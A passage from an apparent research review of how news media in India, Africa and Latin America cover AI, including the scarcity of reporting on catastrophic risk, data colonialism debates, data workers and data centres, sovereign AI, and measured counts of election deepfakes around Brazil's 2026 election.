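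A shortage of specialist staff is the best-supported explanation. Besides the survey's figures on training, 61% of its respondents could not name a leading journalist who covered AI in their region. DW Akademie and CINIA also heard about overstretched newsrooms. MediaCareerNG's *Platforms, creators and AI are changing how Africa gets its news*, a summary of the 2026 Digital News Report, describes traditional newsrooms in South Africa as shrinking. The Institute for Security Studies' *AI and Africa's 'counterfeit' journalists* lists the loss of money and staff in professional media among the dangers facing African countries.

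Yet a shortage of staff should reduce original reporting on every aspect of AI, including job losses and deepfakes. It might even increase the share of stories about catastrophe, because a reporter with only an hour can write up a famous scientist's warning but cannot investigate a government database. The shortage therefore explains a lack of original reporting on catastrophic risk better than a lack of any mention of it. It would also help explain why Nkoala and colleagues found so many foreign names when they counted bylines.

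The evidence for commercial and government pressure is mostly indirect. The specialists in the Pulitzer Center study described large amounts of company publicity and governments that promote AI to justify what they spend on it. They generally believed that most media outlets had financial ties to big technology companies, though Fermiano and Goerg report this as a perception, not as something they checked. One specialist said that anyone who criticises these companies in Africa becomes "the enemy of progress". None of the quoted specialists describes an owner, advertiser or official stopping a particular story. Commercial or government pressure is also not among the main barriers listed in the survey results.

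Pressure also explains the lack of stories about local harms better than the lack of stories about catastrophe. A company that sells cameras to the police has good reason to fear an investigation into wrongful arrests, but little reason to mind an interview about human extinction. The heads of several leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so a wish to please them would not have stopped a newspaper from printing it. Governments may be more sensitive, because one that has staked its reputation on an AI boom might dislike articles proposing that the world slow down AI development.

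Finally, editors may judge that other harms matter more. Some of the specialists clearly think so, but the journalists' preferences are more relevant because the specialists don't commission stories. When Fermiano and Goerg asked journalists which stories they wanted to write or read, 28% mentioned the social effects of AI and 23% its use by governments. Other common answers included regulation, disinformation, health care and the environment. Among the less common answers in the text, the closest to catastrophic risk are war, which 3% mentioned, and "control", which one journalist mentioned and could equally mean governments controlling people. These preferences fit the explanation that editors judge other harms more important, but some journalists may never have considered catastrophic risk, rather than having weighed it and decided against it.

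If editors have weighed local harms against the risk of a global AI catastrophe and chosen to cover the local harms, they may be right. An editor in Nairobi with one free reporter could expose a faulty police system this month, but would be unlikely to discover anything new about an AI company in San Francisco. The main argument against this choice is that a global catastrophe would also harm Kenyans, and Kenyan readers may have nobody else to tell them what it would mean for their country.

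### Telling the explanations apart

The four explanations predict different patterns of coverage, which researchers could look for without interviewing anyone.

| Main reason | Expected coverage | What should increase reporting on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| No access to developers | Stories based on public warnings and documents, but few on events inside companies | A source at a frontier AI company |
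| No specialist staff | Little original reporting on any aspect of AI | A full-time AI reporter |
| Commercial or government pressure | Few critical stories about advertisers or state projects | More independent funding |
| Editorial judgement | Plenty of original reporting on other AI harms | Evidence that convinces the editor |

Allaham and colleagues found that stories about AI harms were about as common in South Africa as in Britain. If local journalists wrote most of the South African stories, pressure and a lack of staff are unlikely to fully explain coverage there, and editorial judgement becomes a more plausible explanation. Such stories were rarer in India, which is equally consistent with several of the explanations.

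An experiment could separate the reasons more clearly. Researchers could ask editors to choose between pairs of invented story proposals that vary at random in the harm (such as deepfakes, lay-offs or loss of control), the source, the days of work required and whether the company involved advertises in the newspaper. If editors still passed over loss of control when the story was well sourced, quick to write and no threat to an advertiser, editorial judgement would be the most likely reason.

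Editors may choose worthier stories in an experiment than they do on deadline. A newsroom's emails about rejected proposals would be a useful check on what editors do in practice, and would also show whether any reporter had proposed a story on catastrophic risk.

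## Discourse studies of data colonialism, extraction and dependency

Some of the local harms that compete with catastrophic risk for editors' attention involve foreign companies taking things such as personal data, cheap labour or water from a country. Scholars often call this data colonialism. Newspapers in India, Africa and Latin America seem to use the idea much less, and when they do complain about foreign AI companies, the complaints are about several different things.

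### What is colonial about data

The media scholars Couldry and Mejias (2018), in *Data colonialism*, set out the thesis, and they restated and defended it in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (2022). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies turn aspects of people's lives, such as their movements and friendships, into data in order to profit from them.
2. Companies do this in rich countries as well as poor ones, though the effects are worst where historical colonialism left its mark.
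3. The profits and the power go to a few companies, mostly in the West and China.
4. What made historical colonialism colonial was that a few people claimed the world's resources as their own and took them on a vast scale. Their methods varied.
5. Taking data on this scale is therefore a new stage of colonialism, comparable to the original seizure of land.

Couldry and Mejias use the phrase "data colonialism" literally, whereas Thatcher and colleagues, by their account, introduced it in 2016 as a metaphor. They argue that colonial land and slave labour made industrial capitalism possible, and that data may do the same for a new kind of capitalism. In *Some thoughts on decolonizing data*, Mejias (2019) says that he and Couldry are comparing the function of colonialism, which was to dispossess, rather than its form.

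Journalists tend to use "data colonialism" more narrowly than Couldry and Mejias do. *Digital independence*, published by the Nigerian news site TheCable, defines it as the unregulated harvesting of data from the Global South for the benefit of others. Couldry and Mejias's definition also covers a company that tracks shoppers in Manchester. TheCable's is closer to what the researcher Michael Kwet calls digital colonialism, which concerns the power of American technology companies in the Global South, particularly southern Africa. A researcher who coded newspapers by Couldry and Mejias's definition would have to include many American stories about privacy.

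### Violence and choice

Segura and Waisbord (2019), in *Between Data Capitalism and Data Citizenship*, agree that companies exploit people's data but object to the word "colonialism", which they call "unthinkable without violence". They particularly dislike Couldry and Mejias's comparison of a digital company's terms of service to the Requerimiento, a declaration in which the Spanish empire demanded that indigenous Americans submit. People who rejected the Requerimiento faced war and enslavement, while those who reject Facebook's terms just can't use Facebook. Segura and Waisbord prefer terms such as "data extractivism", which describe the taking of data without implying conquest.

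Couldry and Mejias accept that data colonialism involves less physical violence than historical colonialism did, but argue that it is still a form of colonialism. Colonial rulers came to rely partly on law and science instead of force, so violence was only one of the ways they dispossessed people.

This reply works only if dispossession is the core of colonialism, which may make the concept too broad. English landowners who enclosed common land dispossessed villagers, but few historians would say they colonised those villagers. Couldry and Mejias could answer that colonisers also claimed a universal right to the world's resources, and that technology companies make a similar claim. But data also differ from land, which a farmer can no longer farm once it is taken. A commuter whose phone shares her location still knows where she is, though she loses control over what others do with the information,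 which may be a serious loss. African Business' *Building AI on African terms* (2026) rejects the popular comparison of data with oil, which it says "confuses more than it reveals".

Segura and Waisbord also point out that companies have ignored many people. Only 54.4% of Latin Americans used the internet in 2015, and the two scholars argue that companies that wanted to extract data from everyone would have connected the rest. Couldry and Mejias reply that American companies are doing just that, by expanding connections and offering access through portals they own.

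Other critics think talk of colonialism leaves out the choices people make. Couldry and Mejias report that the sociologist Antonio Casilli warned that crude versions of the idea treat formerly colonised countries as mere victims. In *The privilege of pessimism*, Arora (2025) contrasts Western despair about digital technology with the hopes of young people in the Global South, who find a little more freedom online despite the risk of surveillance. In *Geography of digital hope*, Arora and He (2025) also describe marginalised users who make a living and build solidarity online.

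Couldry and Mejias answer such critics by stressing that resistance is always local and takes many forms. This answer accounts for activists, but not for a shopkeeper who finds customers through a messaging app and doesn't want to resist. She may be getting a poor deal, but a theory of dispossession doesn't explain her reasons for accepting it.

*Bridge the digital divide without losing digital sovereignty*, an opinion piece in the Nigerian business daily BusinessDay, accuses authoritarian African governments of helping large technology companies in exchange for political control. Opinion writing in BusinessDay also calls it "lazy and inaccurate" to blame the legacy of slavery and colonialism, because the companies began these practices in their home countries. Couldry and Mejias also find extraction in rich countries, but they would conclude that colonialism has spread there.

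*Decolonising “Data Colonialism”* criticises Couldry and Mejias for treating colonialism as a fixed essence, especially when they discuss China. If Chinese companies are colonial because they extract data on a vast scale, readers can no longer learn much from the word "colonial" about which countries were once empires and which were colonies.

### Three complaints about foreign AI

Data colonialism can cover three news frames. In stories about the extraction of data and labour, companies collect people's data without paying them or pay workers badly to label it. In stories about natural resources, data centres use up water and electricity, and their equipment requires minerals. In stories about technological dependency, a country relies on foreign suppliers, who might raise their prices, cut off access or leave the country with little say over the rules. Farías Mota used dependency to explain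 why southern newspapers sound hopeful, but in this frame the newspapers complain about it.

These frames call for different remedies, which can conflict. A data centre owned by an Indian company would reduce India's dependence on Amazon but could use just as much water. A Kenyan AI company could pay its data workers as badly as an American one does. Internet Policy Review's *Data centres or data colonies?* combines two of the frames. It proposes that Latin American governments require auditable figures on data centres' performance, including energy and water use, and warns that countries can become locked in to providers that sell computing, storage and networking together. A study that coded these two concerns as one frame would not show which of them newspapers share.

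### Data workers in Kenya

Content moderators remove violent and abusive posts from social media, and data labellers mark up the examples that AI systems learn from. Companies such as Meta often hire them through outsourcing firms. Fermiano and Goerg credit Time, a foreign outlet, with breaking the story of these workers in Kenya.

Workers have since helped to investigate the industry. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), which draws on workers' first-hand knowledge, found outsourcing centres that do this kind of work in 43 of 55 African countries. Moderators who answered its questionnaire described low pay and short contracts.

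The African Content Moderators Union and Personaldata.io, a Swiss non-profit, produced a similar map, perhaps at an earlier stage of the same research. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya new report alleges that big tech companies tend to be secretive* carries a summary by Rest of World, an American publication about technology outside the West. The map shows data and knowledge flowing from 39 African countries to subcontractors, mostly in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe. These subcontractors serve clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung. The director of Personaldata.io told Rest of World that these companies go to countries such as Kenya because the government there is "a bit fragile".

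Two news reports on the death of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi, a Nigerian moderator, in Nairobi in March 2025 allow a small comparison of African and foreign coverage. Fairwork, an Oxford research project that assesses working conditions, cites both in *In Memory of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi* (2025). The Nigerian Guardian's headline on 11 March was "Nigerian TikTok employee found dead in Kenyan apartment". The Washington Post's headline a day later described moderators mourning a colleague who "was desperate to go home".

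The Nigerian headline identifies her by nationality and employer, as a report of any sudden death abroad might. The American headline is closer to the labour frame because it draws attention to her situation as a migrant worker and to her colleagues. The articles may differ less than the headlines, and other outlets may have reported the death first.

Stories about labour don't always accuse American companies. *The Hidden Kenyan Workers Training China's AI Models* (Dosunmu and Waithira, 2025), published by Rest of World, opens at three in the morning in Nairobi, where a man called Ken watches short videos of waves and yoga several times to decide whether they are in slow motion. A researcher who classified articles by outlet would count this one as foreign, although much of its contribution is a close description of one Kenyan's work.

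### Data centres in Latin America

In Brazil, by contrast, a local outlet broke at least one important story. Global Voices' *The human cost of the data center push in Latin America* (2026) credits Ambiental Media with a March 2026 exclusive that a state government had agreed to simplify environmental licensing for a data centre project. Ambiental Media reported that the company therefore did not have to carry out an environmental impact study or hold public hearings. The story spread from a specialist Brazilian outlet to an international one, the opposite direction from Reuters' reports on the Hugging Face attack.

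Global Voices also reports that the federal energy ministry authorised the project to draw 1.8 gigawatts, as much as a city of six million people uses. That is a constant 300 watts per person, or about 2,600 kilowatt-hours a year. The comparison assumes that the company will always draw its full allowance, so it shows the project's maximum use rather than its likely use.

Reporters elsewhere in the region have had trouble finding out what is planned. *Data centers hide behind NDAs and secrets to settle in Latin America* (2025), by the Brazilian investigative outlet Agência Pública, refers in its title to the non-disclosure agreements that keep details from the public. In an account published by the Pulitzer Center, reporters who carried out an investigation in Argentina write that most people they interviewed knew little about the proposed projects. They compared Argentina with Brazil and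 Chile, where regulation is more developed, to see how far investors' promises went beyond the evidence.

It is harder to say who broke the story in Chile and Mexico, because campaigners often know about such a dispute before any journalist does, and the first article about it may simply be the first to quote them. In an interview published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, a reporter named Jiménez describes work in the Mexican state of Querétaro and on the outskirts of Santiago. In Cerrillos, a municipality of Santiago where Google owns land, the reporters photographed a spokesperson for Mosacat, a residents' movement concerned with water. Jiménez also stresses that the situations in the two countries were quite different.

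Foreign outlets more often treat the disputes as examples of a worldwide problem. Quaiser and Mergenthaler (2025), in their DW report *How AI boom is impacting Latin America, US*, begin with protests against a Google data centre in Uruguay during the country's worst drought in 75 years, then turn to Chile and the United States. They also report that cooling with air instead of water saves water but uses more energy. The German magazine D+C judges the companies more harshly in its headline, *How AI firms are appropriating Latin America's resources*. Ambiental Media's story is more specific because it names a concession by officials that voters could ask them to reverse.

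Generalising from one country to another can mislead readers. Santos Filho (2026), in *Data Centers*, argues that a data centre's effects depend on the local climate, electricity supply, technology and law. Brazil gets most of its electricity from renewable sources and sometimes has to switch off wind or solar plants when they produce more than the grid can take. Its data centres reportedly tend to recirculate their cooling water in a closed loop, and Redata, a new tax scheme for data centres, has a water-efficiency requirement. Evidence from Virginia or drought-stricken Uruguay may therefore be of little use in assessing a site in Brazil.

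Santos Filho's argument is a good objection to some foreign coverage, but it doesn't weaken Ambiental Media's story. If the effects differ from site to site, someone has to assess each site, usually with an environmental impact study, so the argument makes a government's decision to waive that study look worse.

### Sovereign AI in India

Ministers and companies constantly discuss India's dependence on foreign AI, so news outlets did not have to uncover the story, and the resulting articles are often hopeful. On 24 February 2026, just after the New Delhi summit, NDTV's *Ai Sovereignty* page listed the headline "Need For Sovereign AI Sparks Swadeshi Data Centre Surge In India". "Swadeshi" means "of one's own country", and the independence movement used it for the campaign to buy Indian goods instead of British ones. NDTV was using anti-colonial vocabulary in a headline about rapid growth.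 Another headline from the same day described India as aiming for digital sovereignty during an AI "Cold War" between the United States and China.

The hope may be premature. Cámara and Schoemaker point out that shared digital systems like India's UPI need a lot of cloud computing, and that most governments that adopt them to reduce foreign dependency run them on Microsoft, Amazon or Google. They cite Rest of World, a foreign specialist outlet, for this. *AI sovereignty*, an opinion piece in the Indian daily The Tribune, also raised doubts before the summit, warning that AI sovereignty could be an "Achilles' heel" for many middle-income countries.

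British and American coverage of the summit treated dependency mainly as a weakness in India's plans, while NDTV's headlines focused on what the country was building. A coder could classify all of these articles under technological dependency, but the two groups would leave an Indian reader with very different impressions.

Technology suppliers have commercial reasons to talk about sovereignty. Nvidia, the American company that makes most advanced AI chips, has done much to spread the term "sovereign AI", which governments need chips to build. In *Sovereignty-as-a-service*, Grohmann and Costa Barbosa (2025) examined official material that Microsoft, Amazon and Google released in 2022 and 2023. They conclude that the companies responded to pressure from regulators by redefining digital sovereignty as something customers can get from their cloud services. A newspaper that copied the word "sovereignty"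 from a company's announcement might present a new contract with a foreign supplier as a step towards independence.

Huawei makes a similar offer in Africa, where several governments are building local data centres to rely less on the United States and Europe. Jili (2025), in *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa*, reports that Huawei's representatives have publicly promised to help these governments achieve data sovereignty. In the subtitle, Jili calls the outcome the "leasing" of sovereignty, since a government may keep its data at home but depend on a Chinese company for the building and equipment.

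Countries can also be independent in one respect and dependent in another. *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty*, from the Oxford School of Global and Area Studies, sorts Africa's suppliers by type of technology and finds that American companies dominate apps and operating systems, with China secondary or emerging. An article that celebrates a home-grown language model may therefore be accurate even if nearly everyone will use the model on Android, an American operating system.

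### How often newspapers use these frames

Global Voices' *Artificial Intelligence Narratives* (2024) identifies the main public narratives about AI in Brazil, El Salvador, India, Sudan and Turkey and records who promoted each one. In Brazil, all three main narratives concerned regulation. The left-wing government and parts of civil society wanted the country to lead the world in regulating new technology. The conservative Liberal Party wanted rules that would help businesses innovate, and the neoliberal right argued that rules would hold innovation back. Deepfakes dominated the narratives in India and Sudan, while politicians in Turkey presented AI as an unbiased solution to almost anything. The researchers found no important narrative about AI in El Salvador.

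The researchers found no debate in any of the five countries about where the data used to build AI systems came from. This is evidence against data extraction being a common theme. But they also found no local narratives about AI and employment, which is surprising given how much Indian newspapers have written about IT jobs. They found optimism only in Turkey, whereas most counts of Indian and Latin American articles show plenty of it.

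This is probably because Global Voices studied political arguments about data and governance, not a representative sample of news. It gives no figures for how often each narrative appeared. A theme could therefore be fairly common on business pages and still be missing from its list. Global Voices also wants to change how people talk about AI, and presents the gaps partly as a reason for civil society groups to promote other narratives.

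Colonialism, extraction and dependency appear to be uncommon frames, though no available count covers all three. Chilean newspapers seldom used words such as "colonialism" and "extractivism" up to 2022. Mohammed and colleagues found concern about dependence on foreign technology in 12% of their 73 articles, but all 73 were about journalism. In Allaham and colleagues' 27-country preprint, about 310 articles, or 0.7% of those on AI from January 2022 to October 2024, mentioned environmental risks. The share may well have risen since, because many of the disputes over data centres are more recent.

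Dependency can also come up in the technology and business pages, where Nkoala and colleagues found more than half of their African articles. African Business asks who owns the technology that African companies are building on, and what this means for their growth. Ownership matters commercially to a company that rents all its computing power from one American supplier.

Most of the outlets that have investigated data work and data centres are specialists or non-profits, such as Ambiental Media, Agência Pública and Rest of World. Commentary is also easy to find on specialist sites. Tech Policy Press' *around the globe* page for spring 2026 includes "What Does AI Sovereignty Mean for Latin America?" and a complaint that South Africa's draft AI policy fails to use the country's leverage. This criticism also reaches general newspapers, such as BusinessDay and The Tribune, but often as opinion.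 On this evidence, original reporting is more confined to specialist outlets than criticism is. But a search for critical articles will find them, so these examples can't show how common such articles are.

The Reuters Institute's *Five questions to improve coverage of the energy transition in Latin America* describes this coverage as sporadic and superficial, and lists limited resources, ownership and advertising among the reasons. The same pressures could lead larger newsrooms to leave reporting on data centres to others. For example, a newspaper that hesitates to investigate a mine for fear of losing an advertiser might also hesitate to investigate a data centre.

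A proper count is feasible, since *News from Europe’s Digital Gateway* collected 11,842 Dutch news articles about data centres, published between January 1990 and January 2023, and used manual and automated analysis to find the sustainability concerns in them. No one seems to have done the same for Brazil, Chile or Mexico. A quicker test would be to check how many large Brazilian newspapers reported the licensing agreement within a month of Ambiental Media's exclusive, and whether they mentioned the missing impact study. If most did, the resource frame would not be confined to specialists, even if specialists do most of the investigative reporting.

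### Newspapers as unpaid suppliers

Newspapers have a financial stake in one kind of extraction, AI companies' use of their articles. In 2026 the Argentine press association ADEPA published a speech on the subject, *Plataformas, inteligencia artificial y sostenibilidad del periodismo* ("Platforms, artificial intelligence and the sustainability of journalism"). The speaker complained that AI companies had passed over Latin America's news media, which had no comprehensive agreements with them, only small pilot schemes and revenue-sharing offers of doubtful value. The speaker said Latin America must not become a "silent and free supplier of data".

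The speaker complains that AI companies take articles without permission (extraction) and don't negotiate with Latin American publishers (neglect). Segura and Waisbord made a related argument in 2019, that digital companies pursue some populations and ignore others.

ADEPA sums up its demands as consent, compensation and citation. According to the speech, only 0.25% of queries to AI systems lead to a visit to a news site, so publishers lose readers as well as licence fees. Latin American publishers are in a weak position to object because their advertising markets are small and few of them can afford a long lawsuit. Folha de S.Paulo has nevertheless taken legal action against OpenAI, according to the speech. Tech Policy Press reported in April 2026 that Brazil's competition authority had opened an investigation of Google over payments to publishers.

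None of this makes the complaint wrong, but it gives publishers a reason to prefer some critical stories to others. They stand to gain if readers think AI companies take news articles without paying, but gain nothing directly from stories about underpaid moderators or dry wells. ADEPA also wants AI companies to make Latin America a priority, and a publisher that hopes for a licensing deal with an AI company might soften its coverage of that company. The effect could differ between newspapers. Folha's coverage was already fairly critical between 2020 and 2023, before it sued OpenAI, so the dispute can't be the main reason for its tone in those years.

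## Election deepfakes in the news and in measured circulation

A deepfake is audio, image or video made or altered with AI so that a person appears to say or do something they did not. Newspapers in India, Africa and Latin America may find election deepfakes the easiest AI danger to cover without a foreign news agency, because the victim is usually a local politician. Newspapers are good evidence of how much of the coverage of AI's dangers is about election deepfakes, but not of how many of these deepfakes voters see.

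### Their share of the coverage

None of the content analyses described so far has a category for election deepfakes, so none shows that such deepfakes dominate reporting on AI's dangers. Allaham and colleagues found that 34.6% of the Indian articles on AI harms in their sample mentioned malicious use, but that category also includes scams and weapons. Global Voices found deepfakes dominant in India and Sudan but gave no figures.

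Essenfelder and Ranieri's study of two Brazilian newspapers comes closest. Politics accounted for more than half of the articles that presented AI negatively in January 2024, though some of these were probably more about the liability of social media companies than about deepfakes.

The dates a study samples matter a lot, because stories about election deepfakes probably multiply when a vote is near. A researcher could find out fairly quickly how much of the coverage depends on the electoral calendar by coding election deepfakes as a separate category in one year with a national vote and one without.

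### India in 2024

Indian parties used AI openly in the 2024 general election. They translated speeches into several languages, sent voters personalised video messages and made lifelike videos of dead leaders, according to the Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws* (2024). Meanwhile, journalists were dealing with the view that deepfakes were a separate and more dangerous kind of misinformation.

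Fact-checkers prepared for many election deepfakes. In an article for the World Economic Forum (2024), the Deepfakes Analysis Unit describes the WhatsApp tipline it launched that March, less than a month before voting began. The public could send it any audio or video they suspected was AI-made, and it received hundreds of different files. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, reported that most of the submissions had been made with simple editing methods. A tipline for suspected AI fakes should receive a higher share of them than ordinary social media, so this suggests that AI fakes were fairly uncommon, although people would not have reported the ones that fooled them.

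The best Indian measurement is Kiran Garimella's *Generative AI and Political Discourse*. Garimella collected more than a million items from over 1,000 WhatsApp groups in rural India. About 400 people in three villages had agreed to share the contents of their groups. He focused on items that WhatsApp had marked as "forwarded many times", a sign that they had gone viral.

In 2024, Garimella and his colleague Simon Chauchard reported that fewer than two dozen of the 1,858 viral messages they studied, or about 1%, contained AI-generated content. These included political memes, erotic videos and inspirational messages as well as deceptive material and propaganda, so not all were election deepfakes. The count left out text and audio, and the researchers accepted that it might be slightly too low.

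The messages behind this figure date from August to October 2023, about six months before voting began in the 2024 election, though people often cite it as evidence about that election. Garimella and Chauchard thought AI content had stayed rare during the election but gave no comparable count. Three villages cannot represent India, and AI video has improved a lot since 2023. The study is good evidence that little of what went viral in those villages that autumn was made with AI.

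In one Indian village, political messages spread widely on WhatsApp without AI. Garimella, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering Viral Trends in WhatsApp*, classified 604 viral items from the village by hand. Many were about national politics, and these overwhelmingly supported one side.

### Nigeria, Argentina, Mexico and South Africa

Well-known cases from four other countries illustrate the variety of election deepfakes, but not how common they were. Days before Nigeria's presidential election in February 2023, an audio clip circulated in which the opposition candidate Atiku Abubakar and two allies seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Nigerian fact-checkers judged it fake.

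In Argentina's presidential election later that year, the camps of Sergio Massa and Javier Milei both used AI images, many of them obviously artificial, such as one Milei shared of Massa as a Chinese communist leader. A more deceptive video appeared on the eve of the Buenos Aires city election in May 2025. It seemed to show former president Mauricio Macri announcing that his party's leading candidate had withdrawn. The city's electoral tribunal ordered X to remove the video, but many people had already seen it.

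In Mexico, a fake video showed Claudia Sheinbaum, who went on to win the presidency in June 2024, promoting an investment scheme. She warned the public about it. Because the video's purpose was fraud, a researcher might reasonably count the story under scams instead of elections. Before South Africa's vote in May 2024, a daughter of former president Jacob Zuma shared a doctored clip of Donald Trump apparently endorsing her father's new party.

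### The 78 cases of 2024

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* reviewed every entry in the American magazine Wired's database of AI use in the 2024 elections around the world. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote it and regard AI as a "normal technology", concluded that 39 of the 78 entries were not meant to deceive. In 19 of the 22 cases in which candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning, they seemed to be trying to improve campaign material, not to mislead voters.

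For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making similar content without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, and it was never more than a few hundred dollars. They also compared deepfakes with "cheap fakes", which are made with ordinary editing or by mislabelling real footage. In one Indian example, jump cuts removed the word "not" from the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi's statement that Narendra Modi would not win. An Indian fact-checker had reviewed about ten times as many cheap fakes and conventional edits as deepfakes, and in Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to one.

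They argue that this is because demand limits misinformation more than supply does. People tend to accept and share false stories that fit what they already believe, so a crude edit is enough for those inclined to believe it, and even a perfect deepfake rarely persuades anyone else. Nearly all the viral political messages in the village took one side, which fits this explanation.

The review's count of 78 is a poor guide to how many deepfakes there were. It also includes chatbots' wrong answers to voters' questions, which are not deepfakes, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the database may have many gaps. DFRLab's *Brazil's electoral deepfake law tested as AI-generated content targeted local elections* (2024) found 78 confirmed or alleged deepfakes in Brazil's local elections alone, between May and October 2024. That equals the database's global total, so unless the rest of the world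 had almost no deepfakes, the database missed most of them.

The cost of a few hundred dollars also matters more than Kapoor and Narayanan allow. A political party would hardly notice it, but a student with a grudge against a candidate might. The man who cloned Joe Biden's voice for a robocall in January 2024 said it took him 20 minutes and cost one dollar, according to PolitiFact. If AI mainly helps amateurs, it should lead to many more fakes from ordinary people, which would tend not to appear in a list of prominent cases.

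Fear of being caught may also explain why deceptive deepfakes are scarce. According to *Generative Propaganda* (2025), influencers and political consultants tend to make their use of AI obvious or flattering because deception could bring lawsuits or damage their reputations. These risks would deter someone with an anonymous account much less.

### Brazil's rules for 2026

The most recent evidence comes from Brazil, where the electoral court had unusually detailed rules. The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) first banned deepfakes in campaigns with *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024) and added to the rules in March 2026 with *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026). Campaigns that use AI must say so prominently and name the technology. From 72 hours before a vote until 24 hours after it, nobody may publish or promote new AI content that uses the image or voice of a candidate or public figure, even with a label.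 If a complainant would find it too hard to prove that a video is fake, the judge can require the publisher to show how it was made and that its content is true. The 2026 resolution also forbids AI services to recommend candidates, even if a user asks, or to create sexual images of them.

News coverage sometimes made the rules sound broader than they are. OVALE's opinion piece *Deepfakes e eleições* (2026) said that nobody could publish any new AI-made content around voting day, which would include even cartoons.

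The first big test of the ban on deepfakes was an AI video of Jair Bolsonaro, the former president, who was in prison. The party played it at the convention that nominated his son Flávio for president, and it showed Bolsonaro asking supporters to welcome Flávio. Estado de Minas' *Eleições 2026* (2026) reports that on 1 September the court voted five to two to keep the ban, even for deepfakes made with the subject's permission, but to limit it to campaign material realistic enough to mislead. The judges imposed no fine for the Bolsonaro video because the convention was a closed event before the official campaign, and streaming it online did not automatically make it electoral advertising.

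Speed was a harder problem than definitions. When Kassio Nunes Marques became the court's president in May, he warned that millions of people could see a fake video on the eve of the runoff before any judge ruled on it. On 8 May, the TSE (2026) rejected a mayoral candidate's appeal in a deepfake case, some 18 months after the Fortaleza election it concerned. JD1 Notícias' *Lula e Flávio Bolsonaro travaram disputa com quase mil ações no TSE* (2026), citing a count by Folha de S.Paulo, reports that the two main presidential campaigns fought 999 cases at the court, many of them unrelated to AI. The court closed 90 of them without a ruling because the campaign had ended.

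### How many deepfakes Brazil had

Lupa, a Brazilian fact-checking agency, monitored AI content during the campaign through its VigIA project. It collected suspicious political posts, ran three detection programs on them and had researchers check the results. Último Segundo's *Mesmo proibidos, deepfakes tomam conta das redes antes da eleição* (2026) gives the figures Lupa published just before the first round on 4 October. The Rio Times' *Brazil's Election Flooded With AI Fakes* (2026) gives the totals up to 26 October, the day after the runoff. The newspaper's automated AI newsroom wrote that article from a summary of Lupa's final report.

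| | 16 August to 28 September | 16 August to 26 October |
|---|---|---|
| Posts made or altered with AI | 920 | 2,563 |
| Deepfakes | 554 (60%) | 1,145 (45%) |
| Deepfakes from candidates or parties | 29 | 236 |
| AI posts without the required label | 549 (60%) | 1,469 (57%) |
| AI posts from candidates' accounts | 24.5% | 45.3% |
| AI posts on Facebook | 559 | 706 |
| AI posts on Instagram | 365 | 1,807 |

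Lupa had analysed only 972 of the 1,941 suspicious items it had collected by its first report, so working through the rest may explain some of the near tripling in recorded AI posts between the two columns, which are a month apart. Instagram's sudden dominance and the larger share of posts from candidates' accounts could mean that campaigns changed their habits or that Lupa searched in different places. The counts for the days around each vote, when new AI content showing candidates was illegal, allow a fairer comparison. Lupa found 37 deepfakes in that period for the first round and 118 for the runoff.

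The counts also don't show what share of political posts used AI. Garimella's 1% is a share of the viral messages he examined. Lupa started from posts that already looked suspicious, so its 2,563 can't be converted into a percentage of what Brazilians saw. The reported figures also count posts rather than views. A single post can reach millions, so the audience could be large even though the total averages about 36 posts a day, which seems few in a country where 124 million people voted for one of the two finalists.

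The evidence for growth is stronger in Lupa's ordinary fact-checking. Clic Portela's *Conteúdos falsos criados com IA mais que triplicam entre 2024 e 2025* reports that AI fakes made up 39 of the agency's 839 checks in 2024 (4.6%) and 159 of 617 in 2025 (about 26%). Most of the 2024 fakes were scams, such as fake celebrity advertisements for fraudulent websites. The share with an ideological slant rose from 33% in 2024 to about 45% in 2025, which means the number of political fakes rose from roughly 13 to roughly 70. Part of the overall rise could reflect fact-checkers' growing interest in AI, since they choose what to check. Even so, the rise is large enough to make the findings from 2023 and 2024 an unreliable guide to 2026.

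Nearly 78% of the deepfakes in the final count came from ordinary users or anonymous accounts, so rules aimed at candidates miss most of the material. Cheap tools would produce this pattern if they mostly help amateurs and people with little to lose.

Much of the AI content in Brazil's campaign was not meant to deceive. In the first round, 39% of the posts about President Lula were humour or satire, and another 34% attacked him. Veja's *A enxurrada de deepfakes de Lula e Flávio Bolsonaro no primeiro turno* (2026) describes posts that gave him Pinocchio's nose. According to deepfake specialist Bruno Sartori in Pacete's *Na eleição mais afetada por IA da história* (2026), memes predominated and the harm was smaller than people had feared.

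la diaria's *IA, religión y apuestas* (2026) reports that the Brazilian fact-checker Aos Fatos thought deepfakes had become commonplace, but one of its leading examples used an older method that didn't need AI. In 2022 the television presenter Xuxa posted a video criticising Jair Bolsonaro, and someone cut 42 seconds from it and presented it as an attack on Lula.

The result gives no sign that deepfakes decided the election. Lupa counted 466 AI posts that attacked Lula and 165 that attacked Flávio Bolsonaro, yet Lula won with 51.78% of valid votes, according to MercoPress' *Lula wins Brazil's presidency for a fourth time* (2026). He might have won by more without the attacks, but nobody can tell from the totals, because the government also raised welfare payments and his campaign worked hard to mobilise people who had not voted in the first round.

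### What low counts miss

Researchers can see public posts much more easily than private messages. Lupa's first-round count included 559 items from Facebook and three from WhatsApp, probably because of where Lupa could look. DFRLab searched WhatsApp in 2024, but only 290 public groups. Brazil's rules on electoral advertising exempt messages sent privately or in restricted groups, so the court had little view of them either. Garimella told Context that false videos often keep spreading on messaging apps after social media companies have labelled them.

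Lupa and the Brazilian university FAAP found at least 40 viral AI-made political items between February and June 2026. Detection tools often did not recognise them, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026).

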